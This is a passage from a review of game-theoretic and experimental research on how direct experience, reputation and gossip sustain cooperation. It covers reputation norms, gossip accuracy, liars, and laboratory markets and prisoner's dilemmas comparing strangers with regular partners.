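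A separate model supports the same conclusion. *A model of local and global reciprocity* (Kawakatsu, Murase and colleagues, 2026) gives each person a small circle of friends, whose actions the person observes directly, and a large population of strangers, known only by reputation. People use direct reciprocity with friends and indirect reciprocity with strangers. Even with a simple scoring norm, this combination could allow conditional cooperators to resist both defectors and people who help everyone, whereas reputation alone would fail. The strategies with the most cooperation were again forgiving ones, which overlook whichever piece of information about a friend is unfavourable, and they could often resist invasion too.

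In that model, friendship and reputation each support cooperation with people for whom the other is unavailable. Dealings with friends also help to stabilize dealings with strangers.

### Why mixing the sources does not extend the range of cooperation

These findings seem to conflict with Schmid and colleagues' theorem that full cooperation can be an equilibrium at a receptivity, λ, between 0 and 1 only where generous tit-for-tat or generous scoring already makes it one.

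As λ rises, the minimum re-meeting probability either falls throughout or rises throughout. With fifty people, b = 1.8, c = 1 and an observation error of 0.1, it falls from 0.56 at λ = 0 to 0.26 at λ = 0.1, 0.08 at λ = 0.5 and 0.044 at λ = 1. If onlookers make too many mistakes, it rises instead. The lowest value is therefore always at λ = 0, where people rely only on experience, or at λ = 1, where they pay full attention to everyone's dealings.

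Hübner and colleagues gave players in the donation game more memory, letting them consider both people's actions in the latest relevant game, and found that equalizers exist under exactly the same conditions as before.

Receptivity combines the sources differently from the tolerant rule. Suppose Ben helped Ana on Monday and refused Carla on Tuesday. With λ = 0.5, Ana ignores Tuesday's news half the time and otherwise lets it replace her opinion from Monday, so she never weighs one against the other. A tolerant player keeps both pieces of information and helps Ben, because only one of them is bad.

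An intermediate receptivity, λ, can also favor reputation heavily over experience in a large population, because most of a partner's games are with other people. Among fifty people with λ = 0.1, news about Ben replaces Ana's own experience of him 83% of the time before they meet again. The two are evenly balanced when λ is about 0.02.

The theorem and the simulations also concern different questions. For the theorem, Schmid and colleagues asked whether anyone could gain by deviating from a population that cooperates fully as errors become rare. Below the thresholds for both generous tit-for-tat and generous scoring, no strategy in their setting, however complex, can sustain full cooperation in equilibrium, so keeping two records would not help there either. But the theorem does not determine how much people will cooperate above those thresholds when errors are common. Generous scoring, for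 instance, can be an equilibrium even when people refuse each other 15% of the time.

Conversely, a rule can preserve a lot of cooperation without being an equilibrium. Return to the simplified tolerant rule, with frequent meetings and no accidents, and suppose Dan refuses at random in a share x of his meetings. His partners refuse him only when both his last acts were refusals, so he earns

(1 − x²)b − (1 − x)c.

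With b = 3 and c = 1, someone who always helps earns 2. Dan earns 2.08 if he refuses one time in six, and he gains from any rate of refusal below one in three. An unconditional defector soon earns nothing, but an occasional cheat can profit because a single bad signal has no consequences. This tolerance protects honest people who fail to help by accident, but it also protects people who only pretend to have accidents. A simulation that includes only consistent defectors and consistent helpers would not reveal this weakness.

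### Treating both sources as evidence about character

Every rule so far has sorted partners into good and bad. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, developed a simulated player that instead judges partners with degrees of confidence. This "Bayesian Reciprocator" tries to infer what kind of player its partner is from both personal experience and observation.

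In the main simulations there are three types. A selfish player cares only about its own payoff, and an altruist cares equally about everyone's. A Bayesian Reciprocator cares about its own payoff plus each other player's payoff multiplied by its belief that the other is also a Bayesian Reciprocator. In the donation game, it therefore helps if

belief × b > c, or belief > c/b.

The ratio c/b now sets how confident Ana must be that Carla is like her before she helps. With b = 3 and c = 1, she helps if she thinks the chance is greater than one in three.

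She starts with a belief of 50%, and divides the rest equally between the other two types. Suppose 5% of actions are mistakes. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, then gives these beliefs after a single action by Carla, rounded to whole numbers:

| What Carla does | Reciprocator | Altruist | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps at the start | 66% | 33% | 2% |
| Refuses at the start | 9% | 5% | 86% |
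| Refuses after Ana refused her | 66% | 2% | 33% |
| Helps after Ana refused her | 9% | 86% | 5% |

The third row gives much the same result as standing, but without a special rule for justified refusals. If Ana has refused a reciprocator, that reciprocator would think her selfish and refuse her in return, so Carla's refusal is no evidence that Carla is selfish. The last row is less appealing. Bayesian Reciprocators are generous only to their own kind, so Ana stops helping Carla after concluding that Carla is an altruist.

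Forgiveness also depends on what came before. If Ana is 99% sure that Carla is a reciprocator, an unprovoked refusal lowers her confidence only to about 91%, and she keeps helping. At the start, when Ana was only 50% sure, the same refusal would have lowered her confidence to 9%. Tit-for-tat treats the two cases alike, and generous tit-for-tat forgives both with the same probability.

To judge a refusal, Ana has to consider what Carla believed about the other person, which depends on what Carla thought *that* person believed, and so on. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this regress by having each player work out what an outsider would believe after seeing everything that both people saw. The shortcut works well if the two people really saw the same thing.

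### How meetings and observation add up

The simulations used populations of ten, in which types with higher payoffs produced more copies of themselves. The benefits of helping averaged five times the costs, but the payoffs, the options and the number of people affected could vary between decisions. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues first made all interactions private and varied how many rounds each pair played. Selfish players won with fewer than three rounds, and Bayesian Reciprocators were the most common type with three or more. With nine rounds, Bayesian Reciprocators beat selfish players as long as fewer than 30% of actions were mistakes.

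Next, each pair met at most once, and everyone saw any given action with a certain probability. Selfish players won when this probability was low, and Bayesian Reciprocators won when it was high. With enough observation, cooperation survived even when more than 20% of actions were mistakes. Mistakes in observation did far more damage, and selfish players won once these reached 7.5%, even when everybody watched everything. People who have seen different things may disagree about whether a refusal to cooperate was justified, and in this model each wrongly assumes that the others saw the same things.

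Finally, the team varied the number of rounds and the probability of observation together. They found a roughly linear relationship, which suggests that observation can make up for missing rounds at a fairly steady rate. They conclude that direct and indirect reciprocity can support each other, but add that the two may do so independently, meaning that using both may help simply because it gives people more evidence.

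Observation can also help Ana tell reciprocators from altruists when her own good experiences cannot. Both types help her, so she may deal happily with Carla for a long time without learning which type Carla is. If she sees Carla helping people who are known to be selfish, she can tell that Carla is an altruist. In the simulations, players learned to distinguish the two types faster from watching others than from their own dealings. The distinction matters because a population of altruists would leave selfish players unpunished.

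The Bayesian Reciprocator also did well in the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, against rivals that included tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat and every deterministic strategy that remembers one round. Cooperation among the simpler strategies broke down once more than 10% of actions were mistakes, while the Bayesian Reciprocator tolerated two to three times that rate. But none of the rivals was designed to earn a partner's trust and then exploit it with an occasional refusal. Someone Ana is 99% sure about could do this, like the occasional cheat under the tolerant rule. She would eventually notice refusals too frequent to be accidents, but a careful cheat might refuse less often than that.

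### Adding experience of people in general

Ana may also respond to how people other than Ben have treated her lately, which is called generalized reciprocity. Pal and colleagues added this to Schmid and colleagues' model, so that after Carla refuses Ana, Ana may think less of Ben too. They found equilibria that combine direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity, especially when pairs meet often and observers make few mistakes. But the more people rely on general experience, the less forgiving they can be.

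The formulas give the largest share of refusals that people can forgive before someone would do better by not helping. With b = 5, c = 1 and δ = 0.99, a population of fifty can forgive up to 80% of refusals under direct reciprocity but only about 7.5% under generalized reciprocity. In a population of five hundred, the limit for generalized reciprocity falls below 1%. Under generalized reciprocity, if Ana helps Ben, he usually helps somebody else, and the help has to pass through many people before it reaches her again. Each person who helps regardless of how others treated them weakens the link between what Ana gave and what she gets.

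*Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* shows that cooperation is harder to maintain and requires more forgiveness when people's experience with one partner affects how they treat another. Tit-for-tat cannot counteract this effect, which is stronger in densely connected groups.

Pal and colleagues then let players choose between direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity. When new strategies were rare, adding generalized reciprocity reduced cooperation in most settings, even where pairs met very often. At δ = 0.999 and an observation error of one in a thousand, players used direct reciprocity 38% of the time, indirect reciprocity 32% and generalized reciprocity 30%, and those using generalized reciprocity seldom cooperated. In a population where everyone helps through direct reciprocity, players who pass help on do just as well and can take over by chance. Defectors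 then invade because these players don't single them out, and cooperation rarely recovers.

More experimentation prevented this. When one update in ten introduced a random new strategy, there were nearly always some defectors, and players who remembered how each partner had treated them did better than players who passed on their latest experience. Cooperation through direct reciprocity then dominated. With much less or much more experimentation, players used all three kinds about equally and cooperated only about half the time.

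General experience does better in a model without direct reciprocity. Sasaki and colleagues combined general experience with reputation in *The evolution of cooperation and diversity by integrated indirect reciprocity* (2023). Their players always help after receiving help, and otherwise help only people with a good reputation. As under the tolerant rule, they refuse only when two signals are bad, and they can coexist stably with defectors. Pal and colleagues found no such coexistence in their simulations. They think this is because their players could also switch to direct reciprocity, which spreads easily when games are long.

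Ben's reputation and Ana's dealings with him are both evidence about Ben, while Carla's refusal provides little evidence about him in particular. It may still help Ana estimate how common defectors are, which is useful when she meets a stranger with no record. A Bayesian Reciprocator could use the refusal to adjust the 50% belief it starts with, but Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues kept that belief fixed and left learning it to future work.

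## How accurate gossip must be

All three views depend on how accurate people's information about others is, and that information can be wrong in several ways. Suppose Ana helps Ben. Carla may misread the scene and think Ana refused. Dan may never hear about it. Or both may know what happened and still disagree about Ana, because Carla thinks Ben did not deserve help. A competitor of Ana's may also lie and tell everyone she refused. Some of these errors reduce cooperation much more than others.

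### Mistakes, retelling and missing news

Under generous scoring with b = 3 and c = 1, reputation keeps its advantage over experience until onlookers misread a third of all actions. That limit is for people who watch, whereas gossip may pass through several people, each of whom can get it wrong. If every telling turns good into bad, or bad into good, with probability e, a report is wrong after n tellings with probability

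[1 − (1 − 2e)ⁿ] / 2.

With e = 5%, this is 5% after one telling, 9.5% after two and about 20% after five. It passes one third after eleven. Ordinary carelessness therefore does limited harm to generous scoring when chains are short.

Missing news does even less harm under scoring rules. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* reaches a similar result for opinions that can take any value on a scale. In that model, incomplete observation mainly affects how opinions settle and does not change the overall conclusion. Standing, which requires people to know about earlier encounters, is more sensitive to gaps than image scoring. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* gives the example of a helpful person with an image score of +15, who keeps a good name even if an onlooker has missed a few of their actions.

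This may be why people seem to prefer image scoring. The same review describes an experiment with 23 groups of six people, each joined by a player secretly instructed never to help. Under standing, refusing to help this player should not reduce the help a participant later receives. But participants who refused were later refused help almost as often as image scoring predicts. However, they had watched every interaction, so any preference for a rule that works with incomplete information must have been a habit from outside the experiment.

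### How one mistaken judgement divides a group

Disagreement can do far more damage than the mistake that starts it. Suppose Ana, Ben, Carla and Dan all follow stern judging, under which it is good to help a good person or refuse to help a bad one, and bad to do the opposite. They think well of each other and see everything that happens. Then Carla misreads one action and decides that Ben is bad, and nobody makes another mistake after that.

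| What happens next | Ana, Ben and Dan conclude | Carla concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Ana helps Ben | Ana is good | Ana is bad, because she helped a bad person |
| Carla refuses Ben | Carla is bad, because she refused a good person | She was right to refuse him |
| Dan helps Ana | Dan is good | Dan is bad, because he helped a bad person |

Carla now thinks everyone else is bad, and they think the same of her. Whatever they do from now on confirms it. When the other three help each other, Carla sees bad people helping bad people, and when they refuse to help her, she sees them refusing a good person. The four people form twelve pairs of helper and recipient, and help has stopped for good in the six that include Carla.

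The order of events matters, because if Ben had acted first and helped Ana, Carla would have thought well of him again and the disagreement would have ended.

### The leading eight when opinions are private

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, analysed the same case, in which one player wrongly thinks badly of one other. The population always recovers under some of the leading eight norms, but under others it can end up with players who permanently think badly of each other. Recovery was least likely and slowest under stern judging and another strict norm, called judging.

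They then simulated populations of fifty in which errors kept occurring. Each onlooker saw 90% of actions and misread 5% of those. Players could follow one of the leading eight, always help or never help, and they tended to copy those who earned more. With b = 5 and c = 1, the population spent its time as follows:

| Norm on offer | Following the norm | Never helping |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent standing | 89.1% | 10.6% |
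| Judging | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| L1 (no common name) | 30.0% | 65.8% |
| Staying | 24.4% | 70.1% |
| Simple standing | 0.5% | 99.4% |
| L5 (no common name) | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| L4 (no common name) | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| Stern judging | 0.0% | 100.0% |

Under the last four norms, a bad person who refuses to help another bad person earns a good name, so defectors can improve their reputations just by meeting each other. In a population where a third of the players were defectors, followers of these norms thought well of 31% to 50% of the defectors. Players who follow the judging norm do survive, but they end up thinking everyone is bad and help nobody.

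Consistent standing resembles stern judging, except that two people with bad reputations should help each other. It was by far the most successful norm, but cooperation still rarely exceeded 65% when Hilbe and colleagues varied the benefits, the error rate and the share of actions people saw.

These results weaken the case for standing, because that case assumed that everyone agrees. With private opinions and 5% errors, simple standing almost disappears. At the same benefit and cost, generous scoring can be an equilibrium with error rates of up to about 40%. Being an equilibrium is an easier test than surviving in a simulation, but the gap is so wide that how accurate gossip must be has to depend on how people judge what they hear.

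### Why agreement matters more than accuracy

Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, trace the problem to how far people's opinions agree. Suppose Ana must decide whether to help Ben while Carla watches, and let h be the chance that Carla thinks well of Ben. Leaving errors aside, helping instead of refusing raises the chance that Carla will think well of Ana by

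- 1 under image scoring, because only the action counts;
- h under simple standing, because a refusal costs Ana her good name only if Carla thinks Ben is good;
- h − (1 − h) = 2h − 1 under stern judging, because helping Ben damages her name if Carla thinks he is bad.

If people form their opinions independently, h settles at one half under stern judging. Helping then doesn't improve Ana's reputation, so she might as well never help.

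The other norms avoid this extreme, but Murase and Hilbe prove that no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable when opinions are independent. Ana would like to act on Carla's opinion of Ben, since Carla may be her next partner, but she can't infer that opinion from her own. She therefore does best to help everyone if the reward for helping exceeds the cost, and no one otherwise. The best available norm is a rule like generous scoring, under which other strategies do equally well and can spread by chance.

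Forgiveness rescues scoring but does not solve this problem. In *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021) simulated one of the leading eight, L1, in a population with equal numbers of players who always help and players who never help. With 5% errors, L1 players thought badly of each other 11.6% of the time and thought well of defectors 7.5% of the time. When they also overlooked 5% of the acts they should have condemned, these figures rose to 12.5% and 13.9%, because each player decided separately what to overlook and this created more disagreement. When L1 players instead helped a few people with a bad name, without changing their opinion of them, they thought badly of each other slightly less often, 10.9% of the time.

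### Scores instead of verdicts

A more successful repair makes opinions slower to change. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) keeps the leading eight norms but replaces the labels good and bad with a score, for example from −5 to 5. An action that is good under the norm adds one point, and a bad one subtracts one. Anyone with a score of zero or more counts as good.

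In the story above, Carla would have lowered Ben's score by one point and still thought well of him. Ana's help would then have looked right to everybody, and the group would not have split.

Suppose Ben always does the right thing and Carla misjudges 10% of his actions. With only two labels, she thinks badly of him 10% of the time. On a scale from −1 to 1, this falls to about 1.1%, and on a scale from −3 to 3 to about 0.015%, because she has to make several mistakes close together before she thinks badly of him. Real disagreements are less independent than Carla's mistakes, but the simulations also show a large improvement. Four of the eight norms achieved cooperation rates well above 75% with 10% errors, whereas even consistent standing rarely exceeded 65% with two labels. Populations also recovered from a single disagreement more often and in fewer steps.

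Like the tolerant rule, the buffer protects people who cheat occasionally. Suppose Dan refuses to help 30% of the people he meets, all of them in good standing, and everyone sees this correctly. On a scale from −5 to 5, his score still rises more often than it falls, and he counts as good more than 99% of the time. With b = 3 and c = 1, he earns about 2.3 per round, while someone who always helps earns 2.

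People can also use more evidence by judging several actions together. Lab Manager, a trade magazine, describes a rule called "look twice, forgive once" from Joshua Plotkin's research group. People following it consider more than one action and forgive some bad ones. The group found that this, too, can be enough to sustain cooperation.

People still need to agree about each other's reputations when they use scores. Murase and Hilbe's result also covers scores, so conditional cooperation is still not strictly stable if each action has only one observer. In the simulations of graded scores, many people could see the same action, which brings their opinions closer together.

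### How much gossip it takes to agree

People who did not see the same actions can still agree by talking about them. Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023), in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, calculated how much talk this takes. In their model, each person first judges everyone else privately, using one randomly chosen action by the person being judged. They then gossip in rounds. In each round, each person replaces their opinion of every other person with that of someone chosen at random, choosing separately for each opinion. After T rounds in a population of N, disagreement falls to e^(−τ) times its original level, where τ = T/N and e is now the base of natural logarithms.

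In another version, everyone can consult the same person. If each does so with probability Q, disagreement falls to 1 − Q² times its original level, because two people are sure to agree only if both have asked. The two versions have the same effect when τ = −log(1 − Q²).

Without gossip, stern judging always gives way to defection in this model. With enough gossip, a population that follows it can resist both defectors and people who help everyone. Kawakatsu and colleagues give a formula for the minimum, which leads to these values for b = 3 and c = 1 if people make mistakes equally often in judging others and in carrying out their own intention to help:

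| Error rate | Necessary fall in disagreement | Rounds of gossip among fifty people | Share who must consult a common source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19% | 10 | 43% |
| 10% | 31% | 18 | 55% |
| 20% | 59% | 44 | 77% |

Above an error rate of about 27%, no amount of faithful gossip is enough. In the model, stern judging, the least successful norm in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations, can therefore tolerate errors almost as frequent as generous scoring can. But it needs much more communication, especially without a common source. Even at an error rate of 2%, each person has to replace every opinion about ten times before forming new ones. A common source is far more efficient because everyone who consults it adopts the same opinion at once.

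The common source is a random member of the population, who knows no more than anyone else. Consulting this person makes opinions more alike, but no more accurate on average. When people share a mistake about Ben, he loses some help, but they agree on whether Ana was right to refuse him. Glynatsi and colleagues study the extreme case, in which everyone agrees on reputations even when they are wrong.

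Gossip can also introduce errors. If people sometimes pass on the opposite of what they heard, cooperation requires more gossip, and it requires a larger benefit even if the gossip never ends. If people tend to turn bad reports into good ones, stern judging needs less gossip than it does with unbiased errors. A slight tendency to turn good reports into bad ones makes cooperation harder to sustain, but a strong one can make it easier when errors are frequent, because people then quickly agree on who is bad. These results concern only whether other strategies can invade, so a population in which most rumours are negative may be stable and still often refuse to help.

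Even with gossip, populations that began with too few discriminators ended in defection when b = 5 and τ = 0.4.

### Liars and their listeners

The biased gossips in that model distort every report in the same way, whoever it concerns. Liars usually have a purpose. The condition for generous scoring gives a rough idea of how much lying a community can withstand. Let f be the chance that people hear Ana refused when she really helped, and s the chance that they hear she helped when she really refused. Helping raises the chance of a good report from s to 1 − f. If she can expect many further games in a large population, helping can therefore pay only if

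(1 − f − s)b > c.

With b = 3 and c = 1, f and s must add up to less than two thirds. If rivals slander 20% of those who help and nobody falsely praises those who refuse, the incentive to help is the same as when ordinary errors misreport 10% of each group. Slander and false praise weaken the incentive equally, but slander deprives those who help of help themselves, while false praise directs help to those who refuse.

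Nakamaru and Kawata (2004), in *Evolution of rumours that discriminate lying defectors*, studied players who falsely praise themselves. Players in their simulations meet in random pairs and rarely see the same partner again. Each of the 39 strategies combines a rule for playing the prisoner's dilemma, a rule for starting rumours and a rule for passing them on. "Liars" defect and spread the rumour that they are cooperative. "Advisors" cooperate and warn others about defectors.

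Advisors can resist liars as long as their warnings reach others. If correct rumours are rare and false ones spread fast, advisors believe the false ones and liars take over. "Conditional advisors" do better because they pass on a rumour only if it comes from someone who has cooperated with them. Liars never cooperate, so nobody repeats their lies, which reach only the people they tell directly. Under the same conditions, liars defeated cooperators who relied only on their own experience.

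This result favours combining direct experience with gossip. Experience was too scarce to identify every defector, but it was enough to identify untrustworthy speakers. This protects against liars who also defect, but it would not stop somebody who treats Carla well and lies to her about Ana.

*A model for gossip-mediated evolution of altruism* (Seki and Nakamaru, 2016) adds rounds of gossip between games and compares different kinds of false information. Frequent gossip was best for cooperation when nobody lied, but a moderate amount was best when the population included liars or biased gossips. More gossip spreads both true reports and lies further.

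They also compared two ways of listening and found, surprisingly, that players who believed everyone usually did better than players who ignored people they considered untrustworthy, possibly because a listener who ignores someone with an undeserved bad name misses that person's true reports. Conditional advisors can still succeed because they follow a different rule. They decide whom to repeat based on how that person treated them, and do not need to judge a speaker by reputation.

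Players can do well by ignoring unreliable gossip only if they meet the same people often enough to learn from experience how they behave. In Nakamaru and Kawata's simulations, partners met too seldom for this, so ignoring rumours and relying on experience was a losing strategy when lies spread quickly. In their unified framework of reciprocity, Schmid and colleagues sum up both studies by saying that players tend to ignore outside information once it becomes unreliable, but this summary leaves out the need for frequent meetings.

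Later work also differs on how much false information can circulate before cooperation breaks down. Stanford University (2024) reports on a model by Michele Gelfand and colleagues in which players use one of six strategies for exchanging gossip with their neighbours. The prospect of being gossiped about discouraged selfishness, but cooperation thrived only when the gossip was accurate. *On the reliability of unreliable information* argues instead that gossip can support cooperation despite a great deal of uncertainty, and that its relevance matters as well as its accuracy.

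### What real gossip is like

By 2018, simulations had shown that people who act on gossip do worse as it becomes less accurate. But Fonseca and Peters (2018) noted that there was no behavioural evidence that people rely less on gossip when it is less accurate.

Earlier experiments had shown that gossip carries information. Ralf Sommerfeld and colleagues found in 2007 that gossip influenced students playing in groups of nine even when they could see the record it described. In a review, Milinski cites work by the same group to argue that gossip from *several* people spreads a reputation fairly reliably, and that it strongly influenced whom people trusted with money.

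Samu and Takács (2021), in *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation*, tested whether checking with a second person keeps gossip honest, using 234 students in twelve sessions in Budapest. The payoffs amount to a donation game with b = 3c, plus a fixed payment. After five rounds without communication, players could send each other a happy, neutral or sad face about a third player, and everyone rated their trust in the others from 0 to 100. Players with better ratings than a group of five rivals earned a bonus, which gave them a reason to slander those rivals.

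Messages about rivals were mildly more negative than other messages, with the odds of a more favourable face about 25% lower. The chance to ask a second person about the same target removed this bias when the bonus was small, but not when it was large.

Checking did not increase cooperation, however. Players cooperated 30.9% of the time when they could ask for a second opinion, 40.3% when they could return gossip to the person who had sent it, and 41.8% when they could do neither. Overall, cooperation was 38.7% before gossip began, rose to 52.1% in the first round with gossip, and fell to 29.6% by the end. Every session introduced gossip and ratings together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects or show how far cooperation would have fallen without them. Each combination of conditions had only two sessions, so differences between particular groups may also have affected the results.

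The size of the bonus seems to have mattered more. Cooperation averaged 43.7% with the large bonus and 31.7% with the small one, even though the large bonus also gave people more reason to lie. Helping cost 500 forints, and each point of difference in the ratings was worth 20 forints with the large bonus but only 2 with the small one. A player who helped could therefore recover the cost within a round if their rating rose by 25 points under the large bonus. Under the small bonus it would have had to rise by 250 points, which is more than the whole scale.

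Outside the laboratory, people rarely doubt the gossip they hear. Dores Cruz, Thielmann and colleagues (2021), in *Gossip and reputation in everyday life*, sent 309 Dutch adults four text messages a day for ten days, asking about their latest gossip, and collected 5,284 reports. On a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true), participants rated the gossip they received 6.37 on average and gave 63% of it a 7.

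Listeners were slightly more sceptical when the sender's interests conflicted with the target's or the listener's. Each step up in conflict lowered the rating by only about 0.05 points for conflict with the target and 0.11 for conflict with the listener. Hearing the same thing from more people made no measurable difference. Listeners thus hardly use the safeguards that theorists have proposed. When gossip improved their opinion of someone, they were more willing to help that person and less inclined to avoid them, though the study measured intentions rather than actual help.

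Who hears gossip may matter as much as whether it is true. Reports of rule-breaking tended to pass between people who valued the target less. The receiver's relationship with the target was about 12 points weaker than for other gossip, on a scale from 0 to 100. Bad news may therefore reach a person's critics before it reaches their friends, which would preserve the kind of disagreement between Carla and the others.

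### Whether these findings can be compared with ε

None of these results is an estimate of ε. The Dutch study measured how far people believed gossip, not whether the gossip was accurate. Samu and Takács measured how much harsher people were about rivals, which shows a bias but not how often a message reversed the truth.

In models with two reputation labels, false gossip matters when it reverses the label. Peters and Fonseca (2020), in *Truth, Lies, and Gossip*, distinguished exaggeration from misrepresentation. In their corrected results, when gossips were not competing, exaggeration led to about the same payoffs as truth and higher payoffs than misrepresentation. With competition, it led to lower payoffs than truth. An error rate that counted every false statement would therefore overstate the damage in some settings.

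The field data suggest that long chains of retelling are uncommon, because about three quarters of the gossip came from first-hand experience. If each telling reversed 5% of reports and the rest of the gossip had passed through one extra person, about 6% of all reports would be wrong. Bias is harder to dismiss, because people believe almost all the gossip they hear, and lies from one popular source would mislead many listeners in the same way. In the models, by contrast, the mistakes represented by ε are independent for each onlooker and equally likely in both directions.

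To measure something closer to ε, an experimenter would have to compare each message with the action it describes, count false blame and false praise separately, and check how often two listeners form the same wrong opinion. Even a moderate error rate would matter, because generous scoring can still work at b = 3 with 10% errors, but most of the leading eight already fail at 5% when people keep their opinions to themselves.

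## Experiments that compare strangers, strangers with reputations, and regular partners

In the laboratory, a computer can report exactly what each person has done, which removes false gossip. If reputation can replace repeated meetings, people who see an accurate record of a stranger should cooperate about as much as people who have dealt with each other before. The ideal test separately varies how often the same two people meet and whether they see each other's dealings with third parties.

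| | They know only their own dealings | They also see each other's record with others |
|---|---|---|
| **They seldom or never meet again** | Strangers | Strangers with reputations |
| **They meet again and again** | Regular partners | Regular partners with reputations |

Comparing strangers with and without reputations shows whether reputation raises cooperation when players have little experience with each other. To measure how much reputation narrows the gap in cooperation between strangers and regular partners, experimenters also need a group of regular partners.

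*How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?* (Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels, 2004) and *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction* (Duffy and Ochs, 2008) compared strangers, strangers with reputations, and regular partners. *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future* (Camera and Casari, 2009) varied only what people knew, in groups so small that the same people kept meeting. Other experiments compared regular partners with and without reputations. Corten and colleagues used their groups of six, while Vincent Buskens, Werner Raub and Joris van der Veer (2010) had two people repeatedly decide whether to trust the same third person. These comparisons show what reputation adds to experience with a partner, but not whether it can replace that experience.

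### A market with and without feedback

Bolton and colleagues had 144 students at Pennsylvania State University trade over computers. In each round, a buyer and a seller start with 35 cents each. The buyer can keep the money or send it to the seller for an item that is worth 50 cents to the buyer and costs the seller 20 cents to supply. If the seller ships the item, both end up with 50 cents. If the seller ships nothing, the seller has 70 cents and the buyer has none. Buying therefore pays on average only if more than 70% of sellers ship.

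Each of three markets had 48 participants, who knew they would play 30 rounds, half as a buyer and half as a seller. In the strangers market, buyers never met the same seller twice and knew nothing about a seller's past. The feedback market used the same matching, but buyers saw all of a seller's earlier shipping decisions. In the partners market, the same two people traded with each other in every round.

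The table combines the buying and shipping rates from *Trust among Internet Traders* (Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels, 2004). The last row and column are calculated from these rates.

| | Strangers | Strangers with feedback | Regular partners | Share of the gap that feedback closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who placed an order | 37% | 56% | 83% | 40% |
| Sellers who shipped after an order | 39% | 73% | 87% | 71% |
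| Meetings that led to a completed trade | 14% | 41% | 72% | 45% |

Feedback closes more of the gap in honesty than in trust. One reason is that at 73% honesty, a buyer barely more than breaks even, getting back 36.5 cents on average from spending 35, compared with 43.5 cents among regular partners. The honesty figures also include only sellers who received an order. Buyers in the feedback market avoided sellers with bad records, so some of the rise from 39% to 73% comes from buyers choosing better sellers, not from sellers behaving better.

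These shares are rough because each market had only three sessions. When Bolton and colleagues treated each session as one observation, the difference in buying between the strangers and feedback markets had a p-value of 0.08, and the other differences were clearer.

Buyers in the strangers and feedback markets started about equally trusting. Trust then fell quickly among strangers but only slowly with feedback, while regular partners trusted each other more from the start and continued to do so. In the last two rounds, when a good record was no longer worth much, trade collapsed in both the feedback and partners markets. Sellers were therefore honest mostly to secure future sales.

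The strangers' honesty needs a different explanation. In a single-round classroom version, 37% of 30 sellers were willing to ship, about the same share as in the strangers market. When a random device placed the order instead of the buyer, 33% still shipped, but only 7% did when the buyer received a large bonus whatever happened. Bolton and colleagues conclude that these sellers mainly wanted a fair split rather than to repay the buyer's trust. They also cite studies, including a 2001 experiment by Martin Dufwenberg and colleagues, in which people responded to fair or unfair treatment in much the same way whether it came from their own partner or a third party.

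### Why a perfect record was not enough

In the model by Schmid and colleagues, games with different partners support cooperation as well as repeated games with the same partner, if people judge behavior equally accurately in both. Sellers in the feedback and partners markets had the same number of chances to sell, and buyers in both knew exactly what a seller had done before. The model therefore predicts equal amounts of trade in the two markets.

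Bolton and colleagues attribute the shortfall to benefits that go to other people. When Ana buys from Ben, who has never had an order, she learns whether he is honest. If he is her regular partner, she can use this knowledge in every later round. In the feedback market she will not buy from him again, so only his later buyers can use it. Buyers bought from untested sellers 93% of the time in the partners market, but only 77% in the feedback market.

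Buyers in the feedback market were right to be cautious, because buying from an untested seller there returned 31 cents on average, 4 cents less than not buying. In the partners market it returned 40 cents. These returns imply that 62% of untested sellers shipped in the feedback market and 80% in the partners market. Sellers, too, must therefore have seen less reason to be honest with strangers.

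One possible reason is that buyers let their experience with one seller affect how they treat the next. If Ben ships to Ana, he improves his own record, but he also makes her more willing to buy from Carla, which doesn't benefit him. When a seller in the feedback market had shipped last time, buyers ordered 67% of the time if their own last purchase had arrived and 58% if it had not. Among regular partners, the buyer's experience and the seller's record are the same, so an honest seller gets the whole benefit of shipping.

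As a result, a seller's last decision mattered more to a regular partner:

| Seller's last decision | Chance of another order, with feedback | Chance of another order, regular partners |
|---|---|---|
| Shipped | 65% | 97% |
| Did not ship | 33% | 36% |

A seller earns 15 cents from an order by shipping and 35 cents by not shipping. If buyers looked only at a seller's last decision, a seller in the feedback market would earn 9.8 cents per round from always shipping and 11.6 cents from never shipping. Among regular partners, always shipping would earn 14.5 cents and never shipping 12.5 cents. Participants who shipped more actually earned more in both markets, probably because buyers also considered older decisions. But the calculation shows how much weaker the incentive to ship was when buyers had to rely on feedback.

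The computer in this experiment recorded every decision truthfully, whereas eBay traders at the time left feedback for only about half of all transactions. But real buyers can usually choose between sellers, which this experiment did not allow. In similar laboratory markets where sellers compete and feedback is reliable, most of the advantage of regular partners disappears.

### Prisoner's dilemmas with changing partners

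Duffy and Ochs found a much smaller effect of reputation. They ran 28 sessions with 344 students at the University of Pittsburgh, who played a prisoner's dilemma in which both people choose at the same moment. Two cooperators earn 20 cents each and two defectors 10 cents each, while a lone defector earns 30 cents and a lone cooperator nothing. This amounts to a donation game with b = 20 and c = 10, plus a fixed 10 cents for each player. After every round, the game continued with probability 0.9. Groups of 14 cooperated at these rates:

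| Partner and information | All rounds | First half of session | Second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random partner each round, no information | 7.5% | 10.5% | 4.5% |
| New random partner, last action known | 17.3% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| New random partner, average payoff in that person's last game known | 17.6% | 18.6% | 16.6% |
| Same partner for the whole game | 54.9% | 46.2% | 63.4% |

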